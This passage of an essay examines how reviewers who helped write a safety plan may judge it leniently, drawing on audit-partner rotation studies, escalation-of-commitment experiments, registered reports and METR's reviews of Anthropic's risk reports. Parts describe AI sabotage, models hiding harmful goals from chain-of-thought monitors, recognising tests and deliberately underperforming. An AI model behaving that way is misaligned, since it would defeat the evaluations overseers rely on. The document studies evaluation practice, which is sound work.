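Only the lowest grade is purely about authorship. The higher grades also guard against shared bosses and budgets. This seems wise, since Loh and colleagues found internal consultants reluctant to raise concerns about a project they had played no part in. However, the grades mostly describe where the reviewer works, and don't specify how many comments an outside assessor can make on a draft before becoming one of its authors.

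The ISA Working Group's *Guidance for Producing an ISA Plan for Assessing a Safety Case* (2016) advises British independent safety assessors, who work on systems ranging from fighter aircraft to underground railways. The assessor writes a plan for checking the safety case, not for building it, and agrees it with the client. The plan sets out how much of the argument the assessor will examine and how thoroughly. The client may comment on the assessor's documents before they become final, but may not veto them or demand changes.

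Assessors may also read drafts of the safety case, and the guidance encourages them to raise serious concerns early and informally. But their verdict applies only to the final version, and they must treat their conclusions about drafts as background. Formally, they can reject the final version even if they liked the drafts. Because the same person can assess both, the guidance relies on assessors being able to set aside their earlier opinions.

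An assessor can also become attached to the checking plan. An assessor who planned only a quick look at the list of hazards, and later asked for a full analysis, would have to admit a misjudgement. The guidance therefore tells assessors to allow for changing the depth of their checks once they have seen the safety case.

It also warns assessors not to set the depth of their review by the level of risk stated in the safety case. An assessor who trusts a mistaken conclusion that a system is almost harmless will check the case lightly and may miss the error. AI evaluators could make the same mistake if they ran fewer tests on a model because its developer had argued that it was weak.

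### Whether second partners overrule lead partners

Experiments suggest that second partners will overrule a lead partner on some questions. Jones, Strand Norman and Rose (2011), in *Are Engagement Quality Reviews Really Objective?*, asked reviewers to judge a lead partner's decision about a contingent liability (a possible future loss, for example from a lawsuit) that the client's managers did not want to disclose. Reviewers from the lead partner's own office and from the firm's national office both challenged the lead partner and recommended disclosure. When the loss was unlikely, the local reviewers were more inclined than the national ones to require disclosure, despite their closer ties to the lead partner.

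This result reflects better on colleagues as reviewers than Loh et al.'s did, possibly because a second partner is formally responsible for approving the report. But both groups agreed with the lead partner on a separate question, whether the company should already record the loss in its accounts. They may have been right, so their agreement is not evidence of leniency. The experiment also varied the reviewers' ties to a colleague, not whether they had helped make the decision.

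Chan, Duh and Tan (2024) ran two experiments with experienced audit partners, reported in *Does Client Acquisition Impair the Objectivity of Engagement Partners*. Lead partners who had also been the firm's contact with the client while the firm was winning the business made judgements biased in the client's favour. Second partners who knew about this double role did not respond to it, and may have been motivated to favour the lead partner. The lead partners' bias could come from commitment to a client they had helped to win, or from an interest in keeping the fees.

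Regulators have found many problems with real reviews. Compliance Week reports that the PCAOB criticised 42% of the audit firms it inspected in 2022 over their quality reviews. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA (2019), wrote that second partners were often not objective enough, and that even some who had no involvement in the audit had interests too close to other people's. Neither finding shows how many bad audits a better reviewer would have stopped, because a firm can also break the rules by keeping poor records of a sound review.

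Second partners also have little time. In the American data that Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017) analysed in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, the median second partner spent 51 hours on an audit, less than 1% of the median audit's total of about 6,500 hours. A reviewer with so little time has to rely heavily on what the team wrote down and is unlikely to find a risk the team never considered.

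PCAOB's staff review found some evidence that audits improved after AS 1220 took effect, but could not establish that the rule was the cause.

### Audits before and after a change of lead partner

American auditors have had to rotate lead partners since the 1970s. Under the current rules, lead and second partners must leave an audit after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. Rotation is meant to give the old procedures a "fresh look" from a partner who did not approve them.

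Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) found a benefit in China, using records of the corrections that auditors required to companies' draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, but also in the outgoing partner's last year. Perhaps partners become stricter when they know that a successor will soon read their files. If so, some of the benefit comes from expecting a new reviewer, and a company could get it by announcing the handover well in advance.

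By contrast, *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, an American study by Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014), found that financial reporting was worse during a new partner's first two years than during the old partner's last two, particularly at larger clients. Outside the four biggest audit firms, the decline lasted at least three years. New partners may have needed that long to understand the client.

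The largest study is by Gipper and colleagues, who used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014. These clients changed lead partners 3,852 times, about 62% of them because the partner had reached the five-year limit. In their strictest analyses, the researchers compared each client with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies could not explain the results. They examined several signs of a poor audit, including unusual gaps between reported profits and cash, accounts that later needed correcting, and faults inspectors found in the audits. Almost none of these depended on how long the partner had been in charge.

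The later version of this study, *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, also found little support for a fresh-look benefit. Robert Whited, who co-wrote another American study, told CPA Practice Advisor (2020) that his team had found no improvement in the first year or two after rotation.

Gipper and colleagues argue that their study was large enough to detect even small effects. This is convincing for the gap between profits and cash, where they could have detected a yearly change equal to 0.07% of a client's assets. It is less convincing for inspectors' findings, which are a more direct sign of a lenient auditor, because inspectors looked at only about a tenth of the audits. When the researchers counted only the major faults that audit firms found in their own inspections, the rate appeared to rise by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of a partner's tenure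 (*p* = 0.093). That would add about three points between a partner's first and fifth years, compared with an average rate of 8.8%. The result could easily be chance, but the data don't rule out a meaningful decline in audit quality.

The one clear exception to the null results is that companies were more likely to announce corrections to their earlier accounts during a new partner's first two years. This is also the result most relevant to co-author reviewers, because the old partner had approved those accounts and would have had to admit missing something. Yet the accounts that later needed correcting were not concentrated in any part of a partner's term. New partners may therefore have been better at finding old errors, or more willing to make them public, without being any better at preventing errors.

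There are other explanations. The researchers tested many measures, so one might have stood out by chance, though they note that Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans had seen a similar pattern in a smaller sample. Audit teams also worked longer hours in a new partner's first year, and could have found more old errors because they spent more time looking.

### Why rotation is an impure test of commitment

A new audit partner has no earlier judgements to defend and weaker ties to the client's managers, which should improve the audit, but also knows less about the client, which should make it worse. An average effect of changing partners near zero could mean that commitment to earlier judgements doesn't matter, or that it does and the loss of knowledge offsets the benefit of removing it.

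Audit firms also try to smooth the handover between partners. The successor reportedly begins shadowing the outgoing partner up to two years beforehand. Consistent with this, Gipper and colleagues found that at large clients, partners spent more total time on the audit in the outgoing partner's last year. Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client. It also means that the successor is briefed at length by the person whose judgements he or she will inherit, and may help make some of those judgements.

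Clients paid lower fees in a new partner's first year, although the audit took more hours, and fees fell more in cities where audit firms competed strongly. A new partner may therefore worry more than the old one did about losing the client, which would reduce any benefit of having someone new look at the audit.

Other kinds of change affect these factors to different degrees.

| Change | Knowledge of the client | Ties to the client's managers | Past judgements to defend |
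|---|---|---|---|
| New lead partner from the same firm | Lower | Weaker | The firm's |
| New lead partner who shadowed the old one | Slightly lower | Slightly weaker | The firm's, and perhaps a few of the partner's own |
| New lead and second partners | Much lower | Much weaker | The firm's |
| New audit firm | Lowest | Weakest | None |
| Former lead partner who returns as second partner | High | Some | The partner's own |

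Changing audit firms removes past commitments most completely, so it should produce the largest benefit if commitment is the main problem. Gipper and colleagues studied 431 such changes. In their first year, the new firms were more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's controls, which may mean they were stricter. But PCAOB inspectors were also more likely to find fault with the new firms' audits. The researchers think unfamiliarity with the client probably explains both results. Companies also don't change auditors at random, and some may have changed because their accounts already had problems.

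Early changes of partner are even harder to interpret. Clients were more likely to correct their accounts in the year before a partner left ahead of schedule, but the pattern was significant only when retirement or another ordinary reason did not explain the departure. Firms seem to remove some partners for poor audits. A study that combined these cases with routine rotations could attribute an improvement to the successor when it came from removing a poor auditor.

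A cleaner test of commitment would compare judgements made by the same partner. Suppose a partner in the fourth year with a client reviews two valuations, one that the partner first accepted two years ago and one that is new this year. The partner's friendships and financial interests are the same in both cases, so greater leniency towards the old valuation would point to commitment. The researchers would still need independent experts to judge both valuations, because one that has already passed two audits is more likely to be sound. The same comparison would work for an AI evaluator who had helped to write three of a plan's six tests, if the experts scored all six without knowing which ones the evaluator had worked on.

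## Procedures for reviewers who stay on the case

Fresh reviewers and cooling-off periods both require enough qualified people. If only a few specialists understand a type of test, and all of them helped write the plan or work with someone who did, a co-author will probably have to review it. Any protection against leniency then has to come from the rules of the review. Most of the evidence about such rules comes from business experiments and scientific publishing.

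### Limits fixed in advance

If a developer and reviewer agree beforehand what would count as a failure, the reviewer has less room to explain away a bad result. Simonson and Staw (1992) tested this idea alongside five other remedies for escalation. *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, by Pala, Vriens and Vennix, reports that some participants in that study had to write down minimum targets and accept that missing them would mean a change of policy. After bad results, these participants put less money into the failing course of action. Writing out the advantages and disadvantages of every option did not have this effect, so a general instruction to think carefully may be a poor substitute for a specific limit.

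*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested five decision aids on senior executives deciding whether to drop a failing new product. Executives who chose their own stopping rule at the launch stayed almost as committed as those with no rule. A rule set by the experimenters worked much better, and bringing in a new decision maker worked slightly better still, but no aid removed the bias completely. Better information about the risks, or about other uses for the money, did little. Pala and colleagues report the explanation that managers distort such information to justify carrying on.

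The two studies disagree about limits that people set for themselves. Executives may choose easy limits or feel free to change a rule they invented, but that is a guess. It would be safer for someone other than the reviewer who co-wrote an assurance plan to set its pass mark. If that reviewer negotiates the pass mark with the developer, the reviewer has still helped to choose it.

Pala and colleagues found more benefit from information in their experiment. They told business students that they strongly supported a supermarket's discount strategy, then that it was going badly, and let them invest up to €1 million more. Students given no help invested €624,000 on average. Those given a list of factors the company should monitor invested €489,000, and those given a diagram of how the factors affect one another invested €433,000. Only the diagram had a statistically clear effect compared with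 no help, and the difference between the diagram and the list could easily be due to chance. The study had no uncommitted group, so both aids might make everyone more cautious, committed or not.

Preset limits can also backfire when a result only just misses them. In *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), MBA students decided whether to keep selling a new car valve that they had either launched themselves or taken over from someone else. In one experiment, the valve's market share had fallen to 23.75%, and some students knew that the company required at least 25%. In the other, the share was 9.5% and the limit was 10%.

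| Students and result | Continued, limit stated | Continued, no limit stated |
|---|---|---|
| Launched it, share of 23.75% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Took it over, share of 23.75% | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| Launched it, share of 9.5% | 65% | 60% |
| Took it over, share of 9.5% | 56% | 25% |

The limit made the newcomers much more likely to continue, even though the product had failed to meet it. Liang thinks they began treating the limit as a target almost within reach. They may also have taken it as a sign of how poor a result the company would accept, which made the product's result look less bad. The newcomers lost most of their advantage over the people who had launched the product.

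Nobody forced the students to obey the limit, so the experiments show what happens when people are free to overrule one. AI evaluators often have a good excuse to overrule a limit, because a model's score varies from run to run. If a model barely fails, a committed reviewer can call the result noise and ask for another run. The plan should state in advance what happens after a near miss. Larger failures may be less of a problem. Liang cites a 1989 study by Kernan and Lord in which people with explicit goals persisted more after moderately bad results but less after very bad ones.

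Even a well-chosen limit applies only to the results, so it does nothing about a badly chosen test.

### Accountability for the process

Simonson and Staw told some participants that evaluators would judge how well they made their decisions, and others that evaluators would judge how their first investment turned out. Those who expected to be judged on their process put less money into the failing course, while those who expected to be judged on the outcome tended to put in more. This makes sense if people want to protect their reputations, because someone judged on process can stop without harming theirs, but someone judged on the outcome needs the project to recover.

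The finding has not replicated. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and found no effect. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger form of accountability, and again found no effect of either process or outcome accountability. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists this as the only replication of the 1992 study and records it as failed. The result for minimum targets therefore still rests on the original experiment and on the mixed findings about executives.

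Related research gives only limited support to process accountability. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) ran two experiments and found that neither process nor outcome accountability changed how strongly people avoided losses. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) found that process accountability improved some judgements, but they argue that it is not always better than outcome accountability.

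A supervisor who reads a reviewer's notes every week might have more influence than a single instruction in an experiment. But the supervisor could still miss the bias, because the committed students Schultze and colleagues studied chose balanced reading and showed bias only in how they rated it.

One other method that worked for Simonson and Staw was reducing people's worries about having to justify themselves. This is compatible with the results of Dunegan and colleagues, whose managers were most likely to continue after hearing that their earlier spending showed good judgement, because praising a decision is different from making it safe to reverse. An organisation could promise that withdrawing an approval will not harm a reviewer's career, without telling the reviewer that the approval was wise.

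### Defeaters and countercases

A committed reviewer may not look hard for reasons to reject a plan unless the procedure demands it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) make the search for defeaters a required part of a safety case, just as engineers have to search for hazards. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support a claim, and a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. For example, a developer might claim that a model can't find software vulnerabilities because it failed a set of exercises. Proof that the testers used poor prompts would undercut the claim, while a customer's record of the model finding a vulnerability would rebut it.

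To identify weak evidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One of the measures they discuss is

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)),

where P(*e* | *c*) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | not *c*) is its probability if the claim is false. Suppose that a model has a 90% chance of failing the exercises if it really can't find vulnerabilities, and a 60% chance of failing them if it can but the prompts are poor. The measure is then 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.2, so the failure is weak evidence. If better prompts cut the second probability to 10%, the measure rises to 0.8. Bloomfield and Rushby think rough ratings such as "low" and "high" are usually enough. A co-author could still pick convenient numbers, but colleagues can at least dispute a number that is on paper.

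Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest building a countercase, an argument that the system's main safety claim is false. A separate team could write it, and would need only one strong defeater to succeed. A team that ignores the original argument may produce irrelevant objections, so Bloomfield and Rushby propose starting from the original and attacking each of its claims.

Some doubts will remain. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the example of a system that is designed to survive two faults but might one day suffer three. Evaluators may accept that risk, but they should do so deliberately and record the decision. The review should end with a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators set out their understanding of the system, their assessment of the case and their decision on deployment.

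Hawkins wants the people who write a safety case to challenge it themselves each time they add a level of argument. In his example, the safety case for an insulin pump at first covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. When the writers look for challenges, they find a fourth hazard, allergic reactions, which the materials in earlier pumps had caused. The writers can rebut a challenge, change the system or the argument, or add evidence that a doubtful step is sound. They can also set rules for using the system or monitor it in service. The safety case still goes to an independent review afterwards.

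Neither proposal includes a test on reviewers. Bloomfield and Rushby reported some success in training engineers but left evaluating the usefulness of countercases for later, and Hawkins worked through a simplified example. The closest thing to a practical trial is QNX's search for doubts about its operating system, which found new problems but had no comparison group.

Recording doubts could even strengthen a co-author's commitment to the plan. A co-author who has marked a defeater as resolved may be slow to take it seriously when it comes up again, like the people in the 2010 experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues who had refuted early criticism of their choice. Someone else should therefore decide whether the defeater has been resolved, and the record should state what evidence would reopen the question.

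### Devil's advocates and people who really disagree

If no separate team is available, one co-author could act as devil's advocate, with the job of objecting to the plan whatever their own opinion. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 summary by Schwenk, who found that people made better judgements after hearing a devil's advocate than without one. But according to Pala and colleagues, experiments gave only marginal support to Schwenk's proposal that a devil's advocate would reduce escalation.

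Listeners may not take an objection seriously if they think the speaker is only playing a part. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) describes an earlier experiment in which a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. People who really disagreed had prompted others to think more widely.

Disagreement also helps groups use what their members know. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining the parts. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same inferior candidate hardly ever succeeded, while those that began with some disagreement made better decisions. Co-authors who all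 like their plan are in much the same position as the groups that agreed from the start.

*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports the most relevant experiment. Participants first said how they would divide money between two options, and were then placed in groups of three who either agreed or disagreed. Some groups of each kind also had a devil's advocate. Over several decisions, escalation fell in the groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. The formal role may have given the dissenters' objections time and attention they would not otherwise have received. However, less escalation does not guarantee better decisions.

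A panel of co-authors should therefore choose as its objector someone who argued against part of the plan when the others agreed to it. A co-author working alone has no such colleague, but could put more effort into the role than a devil's advocate usually does. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, describes an investment company whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing about why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about what they wrote. The interviewee calls this a "clone of authentic dissent". One company's practice is weak evidence, but a reviewer who spends several days writing the case against the plan will at least find it harder to raise only token objections.

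### Binding the reviewer to the plan

At scientific journals, the opposite risk is that reviewers will reject a sound study because they dislike its results. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) explains how almost 300 journals try to prevent this. For a registered report, reviewers judge the research question and methods before the study is done. If they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the article whatever the results, provided that the researchers follow the protocol and interpret the evidence fairly. After the study, the same reviewers or new ones check that both conditions were met, but they are not allowed to reopen the argument about the methods.

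Registered reports contain more unwelcome results. In psychology, 56% of them failed to confirm their first hypothesis, compared with 4% of ordinary articles. Chambers and Tzavella caution that researchers may use the format for riskier hypotheses, or that the format may attract unusually careful researchers.

AI evaluations could benefit from the same discipline. A reviewer who expected a model to be dangerous might accept a test and then call it worthless once the model passes, while one committed to the plan might relax the pass mark if the model fails. Binding both sides to the test and the pass mark would prevent both problems and protect a developer that has spent months running the tests its reviewer asked for.

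Journals very rarely reject a registered report at the second stage. The rate was zero at *Cortex*, *European Journal of Neuroscience* and *Royal Society Open Science*, where Chambers edited registered reports. A study can still be rejected if it fails quality checks that the authors and the journal had agreed on, or if it departs from the protocol. PsychOpen's *Registered Reports* rules let editors revoke an acceptance if they or the reviewers consider the departures too great, and Taylor & Francis' *Guidance on submitting a Registered Report* warns authors that even a minor departure could lead to rejection.

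The zero does not show that the approved methods were sound. A reviewer who notices a flaw at the second stage should mention it, but the editor will usually just ask the authors to discuss it as a limitation. The exception is a severe error that the editor, the reviewers and the authors all recognise. If AI evaluators copied this rule exactly, a developer could veto a finding that its own plan was inadequate.

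Journals can use such a strict rule because other scientists can criticise or repeat a flawed study after it appears. If a reviewer wrongly approves a dangerous AI system, people may be harmed before anyone corrects the mistake. Reviewers should therefore be free to declare the plan itself inadequate, as the FDA can when a serious scientific problem emerges after it has agreed to a trial's design.

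To keep that freedom from becoming an excuse to reject unwelcome results, evaluators could borrow from results-blind review, which at least 13 journals offer. In this process, reviewers judge a finished study's methods before seeing its results. A reviewer who helped write the plan could reread it after the tests are over and, before opening the scores, record whether it still seems adequate. This would not catch flaws that only the scores reveal.

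### An example entry in an evaluation plan

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model and claims that it would give a novice little help breaking into company networks. The reviewer helped choose the test and will also review the results.

| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Test | The model attempts 100 hacking exercises once each, after testers have spent two weeks improving its prompts and tools. |
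| Pass threshold | The model solves no more than 4 exercises. A specialist from another institute, who did not help write the plan, set this number. |
| Near misses | A score of 5 is a failure. The testers may repeat the run only if they report a technical fault before seeing the score. |
| Reservation at signing | The reviewer asked for six weeks of work on prompts and tools, because two may not bring out the model's full ability. A much higher score with better tools would confirm this doubt. |
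| Findings that void the agreement | Someone gets the model to solve 10 or more exercises with better prompts or tools. There is evidence that the model recognised the test and held back. Someone identifies a serious route to harm that the exercises do not cover. |
| Who decides | The regulator's chief scientist, who had no part in the plan, decides whether a finding voids it. The reviewer advises in writing, and anyone may submit a finding. |

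The specialist chose 4 because a model with a 10% chance of solving each exercise would solve 4 or fewer only about 2% of the time, if its successes are independent. If the tested model solved 5, the reviewer could truthfully object that the 10% model would solve 5 or fewer only 6% of the time, so the result is still reassuring. But the reviewer could make much the same case for a score of 6, where the figure is 12%. The entry fixes the cutoff before anyone has a score to defend. It also takes perhaps a day of the outside specialist's time, which is easier to arrange than a full second review.

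Suppose the model solves only 2 exercises and passes. A week before the release, an outside researcher builds a better tool and gets the model to solve 12. This voids the agreement, even though the developer followed the plan. The reviewer can admit that the test was inadequate without contradicting anything they signed, because they had recorded this possibility as a reservation. A planned decision to stop has a similar advantage in Boulding, Guha and Staelin's work on real options. Each reservation has to name a finding that would confirm it, because otherwise a reviewer could record twenty vague doubts and point to whichever one came true.

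The researcher can send the result directly to the chief scientist, since a committed reviewer might not pass it on. The chief scientist may still need the reviewer's help to understand it. If the reviewer advises that the new tool is unrealistic, the chief scientist should let the researcher reply before deciding.

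## Outside evaluators who comment on AI developers' risk reports

METR has produced the most detailed public record of an evaluator commenting on an AI developer's safety argument and then judging it. Since October 2025 it has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its current models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so they work much like safety cases. METR's reviews also describe what it asked Anthropic for, what Anthropic changed, and how much control Anthropic had over the published text.

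Anthropic wrote the risk reports and revised them in response to METR's comments, so METR judged some passages that existed only because it had asked for them.

### A report and a review revised together

In the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, the company argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its three main claims were that the models were unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not hide their reasoning while doing them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It also examined nine ways that sabotage could lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. The report came out with two reviews, one by a team inside the company and one by METR.

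A few METR employees had commented informally and as individuals on early drafts of Anthropic's risk report before the official review began on August 20, 2025. METR does not state whether the same people later worked on the review. Over the next two months, METR asked questions, Anthropic answered them and revised its report, and METR revised its review to match. METR agreed with the final report's conclusion that the risk was low.

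An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. METR called an issue significant if it created real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. Some of the 12 issues in the published version were new, so it must have left out more than 11 of the original 23.

If 3 of the 12 issues were new, then 14 of the original issues disappeared. Anthropic may have fixed all 14. Or it may have fixed 8 and added a reassuring sentence about each of the other 6, and METR may have accepted those sentences because it had suggested them or because Anthropic had been so responsive. METR published only the final list, which would be the same in both cases, so outsiders can't check whether Anthropic dealt with the old issues.

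METR also had to judge how Anthropic had followed METR's advice. The advice may well have been good, but METR was not a neutral judge of it. METR had recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted information about how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model. Anthropic added some details, and METR then found the remaining redactions appropriate. METR had also proposed that Anthropic stop putting unnecessary training pressure on the model's written reasoning, and it called the company's plans to do so promising.

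On the other hand, METR kept three significant objections in the published review. One was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without ever writing about them in its reasoning. Another was that Anthropic had underestimated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test and behave better during it. These objections weakened two of Anthropic's three main claims, so METR would have had the most reason to drop them if it had wanted to please the company.

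### The checklist and a corrected answer

Near the start of the review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on. METR had used a similar list when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, that the model had never deliberately done badly on a test, and that METR had access to every tool that would improve the model's performance.

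Several items concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR wanted to assume that Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour. A model penalised for this may learn to leave such thoughts out of its reasoning and misbehave anyway, which would give people who monitor the reasoning false confidence.

Anthropic first answered that training pressure on the chain of thought had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that it may not have been. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR cited the new answer as a reason to doubt that Opus 4 would reveal bad goals in its reasoning.

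This is the clearest case in the record of a reviewer's involvement improving a safety argument. Someone who had read only the first set of answers would have seen "negligible" and might not have questioned it. But the case is weak evidence against commitment, because the error was in Anthropic's answer, not in METR's own list of questions.

METR took two precautions that could have revealed a question missing from the checklist. The checklist ended with a request that Anthropic confirm it had shared any other information researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. This covers missing questions only if the company recognises what is essential. METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. By the time it published the review, it had interviewed only one, who had said nothing substantially inconsistent with those answers.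 METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, so other evaluators can look for missing questions but can't check what Anthropic wrote.

### One review for each version

In 2026, METR changed how it reported its conclusions. On February 11, Anthropic sent it a sabotage risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic revised the report by March 3. METR published both the February version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* and an updated review of the March text. It recommends that readers use the February version, because that version covers the report as METR originally received it.

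| | February version | March version |
|---|---|---|
| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Anthropic's usual training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Opus 4.6 could not hide such goals from Anthropic's tests | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe is very low but not negligible | Agree | Agree |

The number of issues fell, as it did in 2025, but this time METR printed the text of every issue it removed. For example, it had objected that Anthropic's case for the safety of its training dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although bad goals could also arise in other stages of training. METR dropped this objection after the revision, and readers can check whether Anthropic's additions answer it.

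The two lists also show that some problems were much easier to fix than others. In several of the removed issues, METR had asked Anthropic to state its claims more precisely or explain its reasoning. Some of the significant issues that remained called for new research, such as measuring how well Opus 4.6 can reason without writing anything down. A shrinking list may therefore mean that the developer did the easy work first. One odd exception was METR's request that Anthropic state its assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale. The 2025 report had included this assumption, and restoring it would have taken one sentence, but it was still missing in March.

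Paired reviews prevent undisclosed fixes like the one available to Tim, the fictional auditor who could repair a broken procedure without telling the audit committee. METR can help a developer improve a weak argument and still leave a public record that the argument was weak. The February review also shows what METR thought before Anthropic had adopted METR's latest suggestions, when METR had less of its own work to defend.

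Some of METR's influence came earlier, because Anthropic already knew METR's objections to the 2025 report when it wrote the new one. The February review also incorporates some private discussion. METR had been concerned that Anthropic's training might reward models for seeking power, and classed this as a significant issue. Anthropic then described the results of an automatic scan of its training tasks. The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but employees had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded the issue to minor in both reviews. METR discloses this change, but readers can't see the information that led to it.

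Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both reviews. The only change it required was that METR reword one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 was trained. This is reassuring about the finished reviews, but METR knew about the veto while writing them, and that knowledge could have made it more cautious. A veto could have this effect on any reviewer, whether or not the reviewer was committed to the plan.

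### An acceptable conclusion from inadequate evidence

METR's May 2026 review comes closest to the verdict that a committed reviewer should find hardest to give. It examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for its models, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

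The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had modestly better tools. Five of the 16 participants initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises almost every part of this survey. The lowest answer employees could choose was a probability below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. A heading above the question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk, and those people may have felt some pressure to change their minds.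 METR received only summaries of those conversations, but it had no particular reason to think the pressure had been strong.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but called the report's evidence inadequate, writing that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests had suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and because nobody had credibly reported the model doing so during months of public use.

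Reviewers who think a model is harmless can easily conclude that the argument for its safety is good enough, especially if they helped to improve that argument. METR kept the two judgements separate. But nothing in its account suggests that it helped to design the survey, and it saw the questions only when Anthropic shared them in correspondence. METR could reject the survey without rejecting any of its own work, so this review doesn't show how it would treat evidence that it had helped to plan.

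METR's grading scale made the verdict easy to miss. METR grades an issue critical only if it is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's conclusion. Since METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons, it graded no issue critical, and someone who looked only at the grades would think the report had passed. METR noted that without the outside evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues critical. Grading the argument as if no other evidence existed would avoid this problem.

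METR again wrote an original review and an updated one, and it dropped two issues from the update. The significant issue was that Anthropic had counted one of the five surveyed employees as saying the model fell short of the threshold, though that employee had never directly said so. The minor issue was that Anthropic's report left out the word "modest" when it described the improved tools, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

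METR dropped these issues before Anthropic had made the changes because it expected the company to correct both passages. It promised another review if the public version differed in a way that affected its opinion. Both corrections were simple, so the risk was small. But if reviewers did the same for a promised experiment, they would be giving a developer credit for evidence that might be unfavorable or never be produced.

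METR also corrected itself over the miscounted answer. In its March reviews, it had written that all five employees changed their answers to negative ones. By May it had learned that this was wrong, and it classed the error as a significant issue in Anthropic's report. The reversal was small, and METR could reasonably blame the information it had received, but a reviewer determined to look consistent would have had a reason to drop the matter.

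### Stricter findings with more access

Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could still veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor edits after Anthropic's feedback but changed no conclusions.

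METR had much better access when it reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also concluded that the August report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

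The dispute was partly about a phrase in the public report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote there that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR could make this criticism only because it had read both versions.

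| METR's review | Conclusion METR accepted | Main criticism | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk is low | The model might hide bad goals without writing about them | Review before publication under a confidentiality agreement |
| March 2026 | Sabotage risk is very low but not negligible | Alignment tests may miss bad behaviour, and few tests limit what the model could do | Veto and redaction |
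| May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | The report's evidence is inadequate | Veto and redaction |
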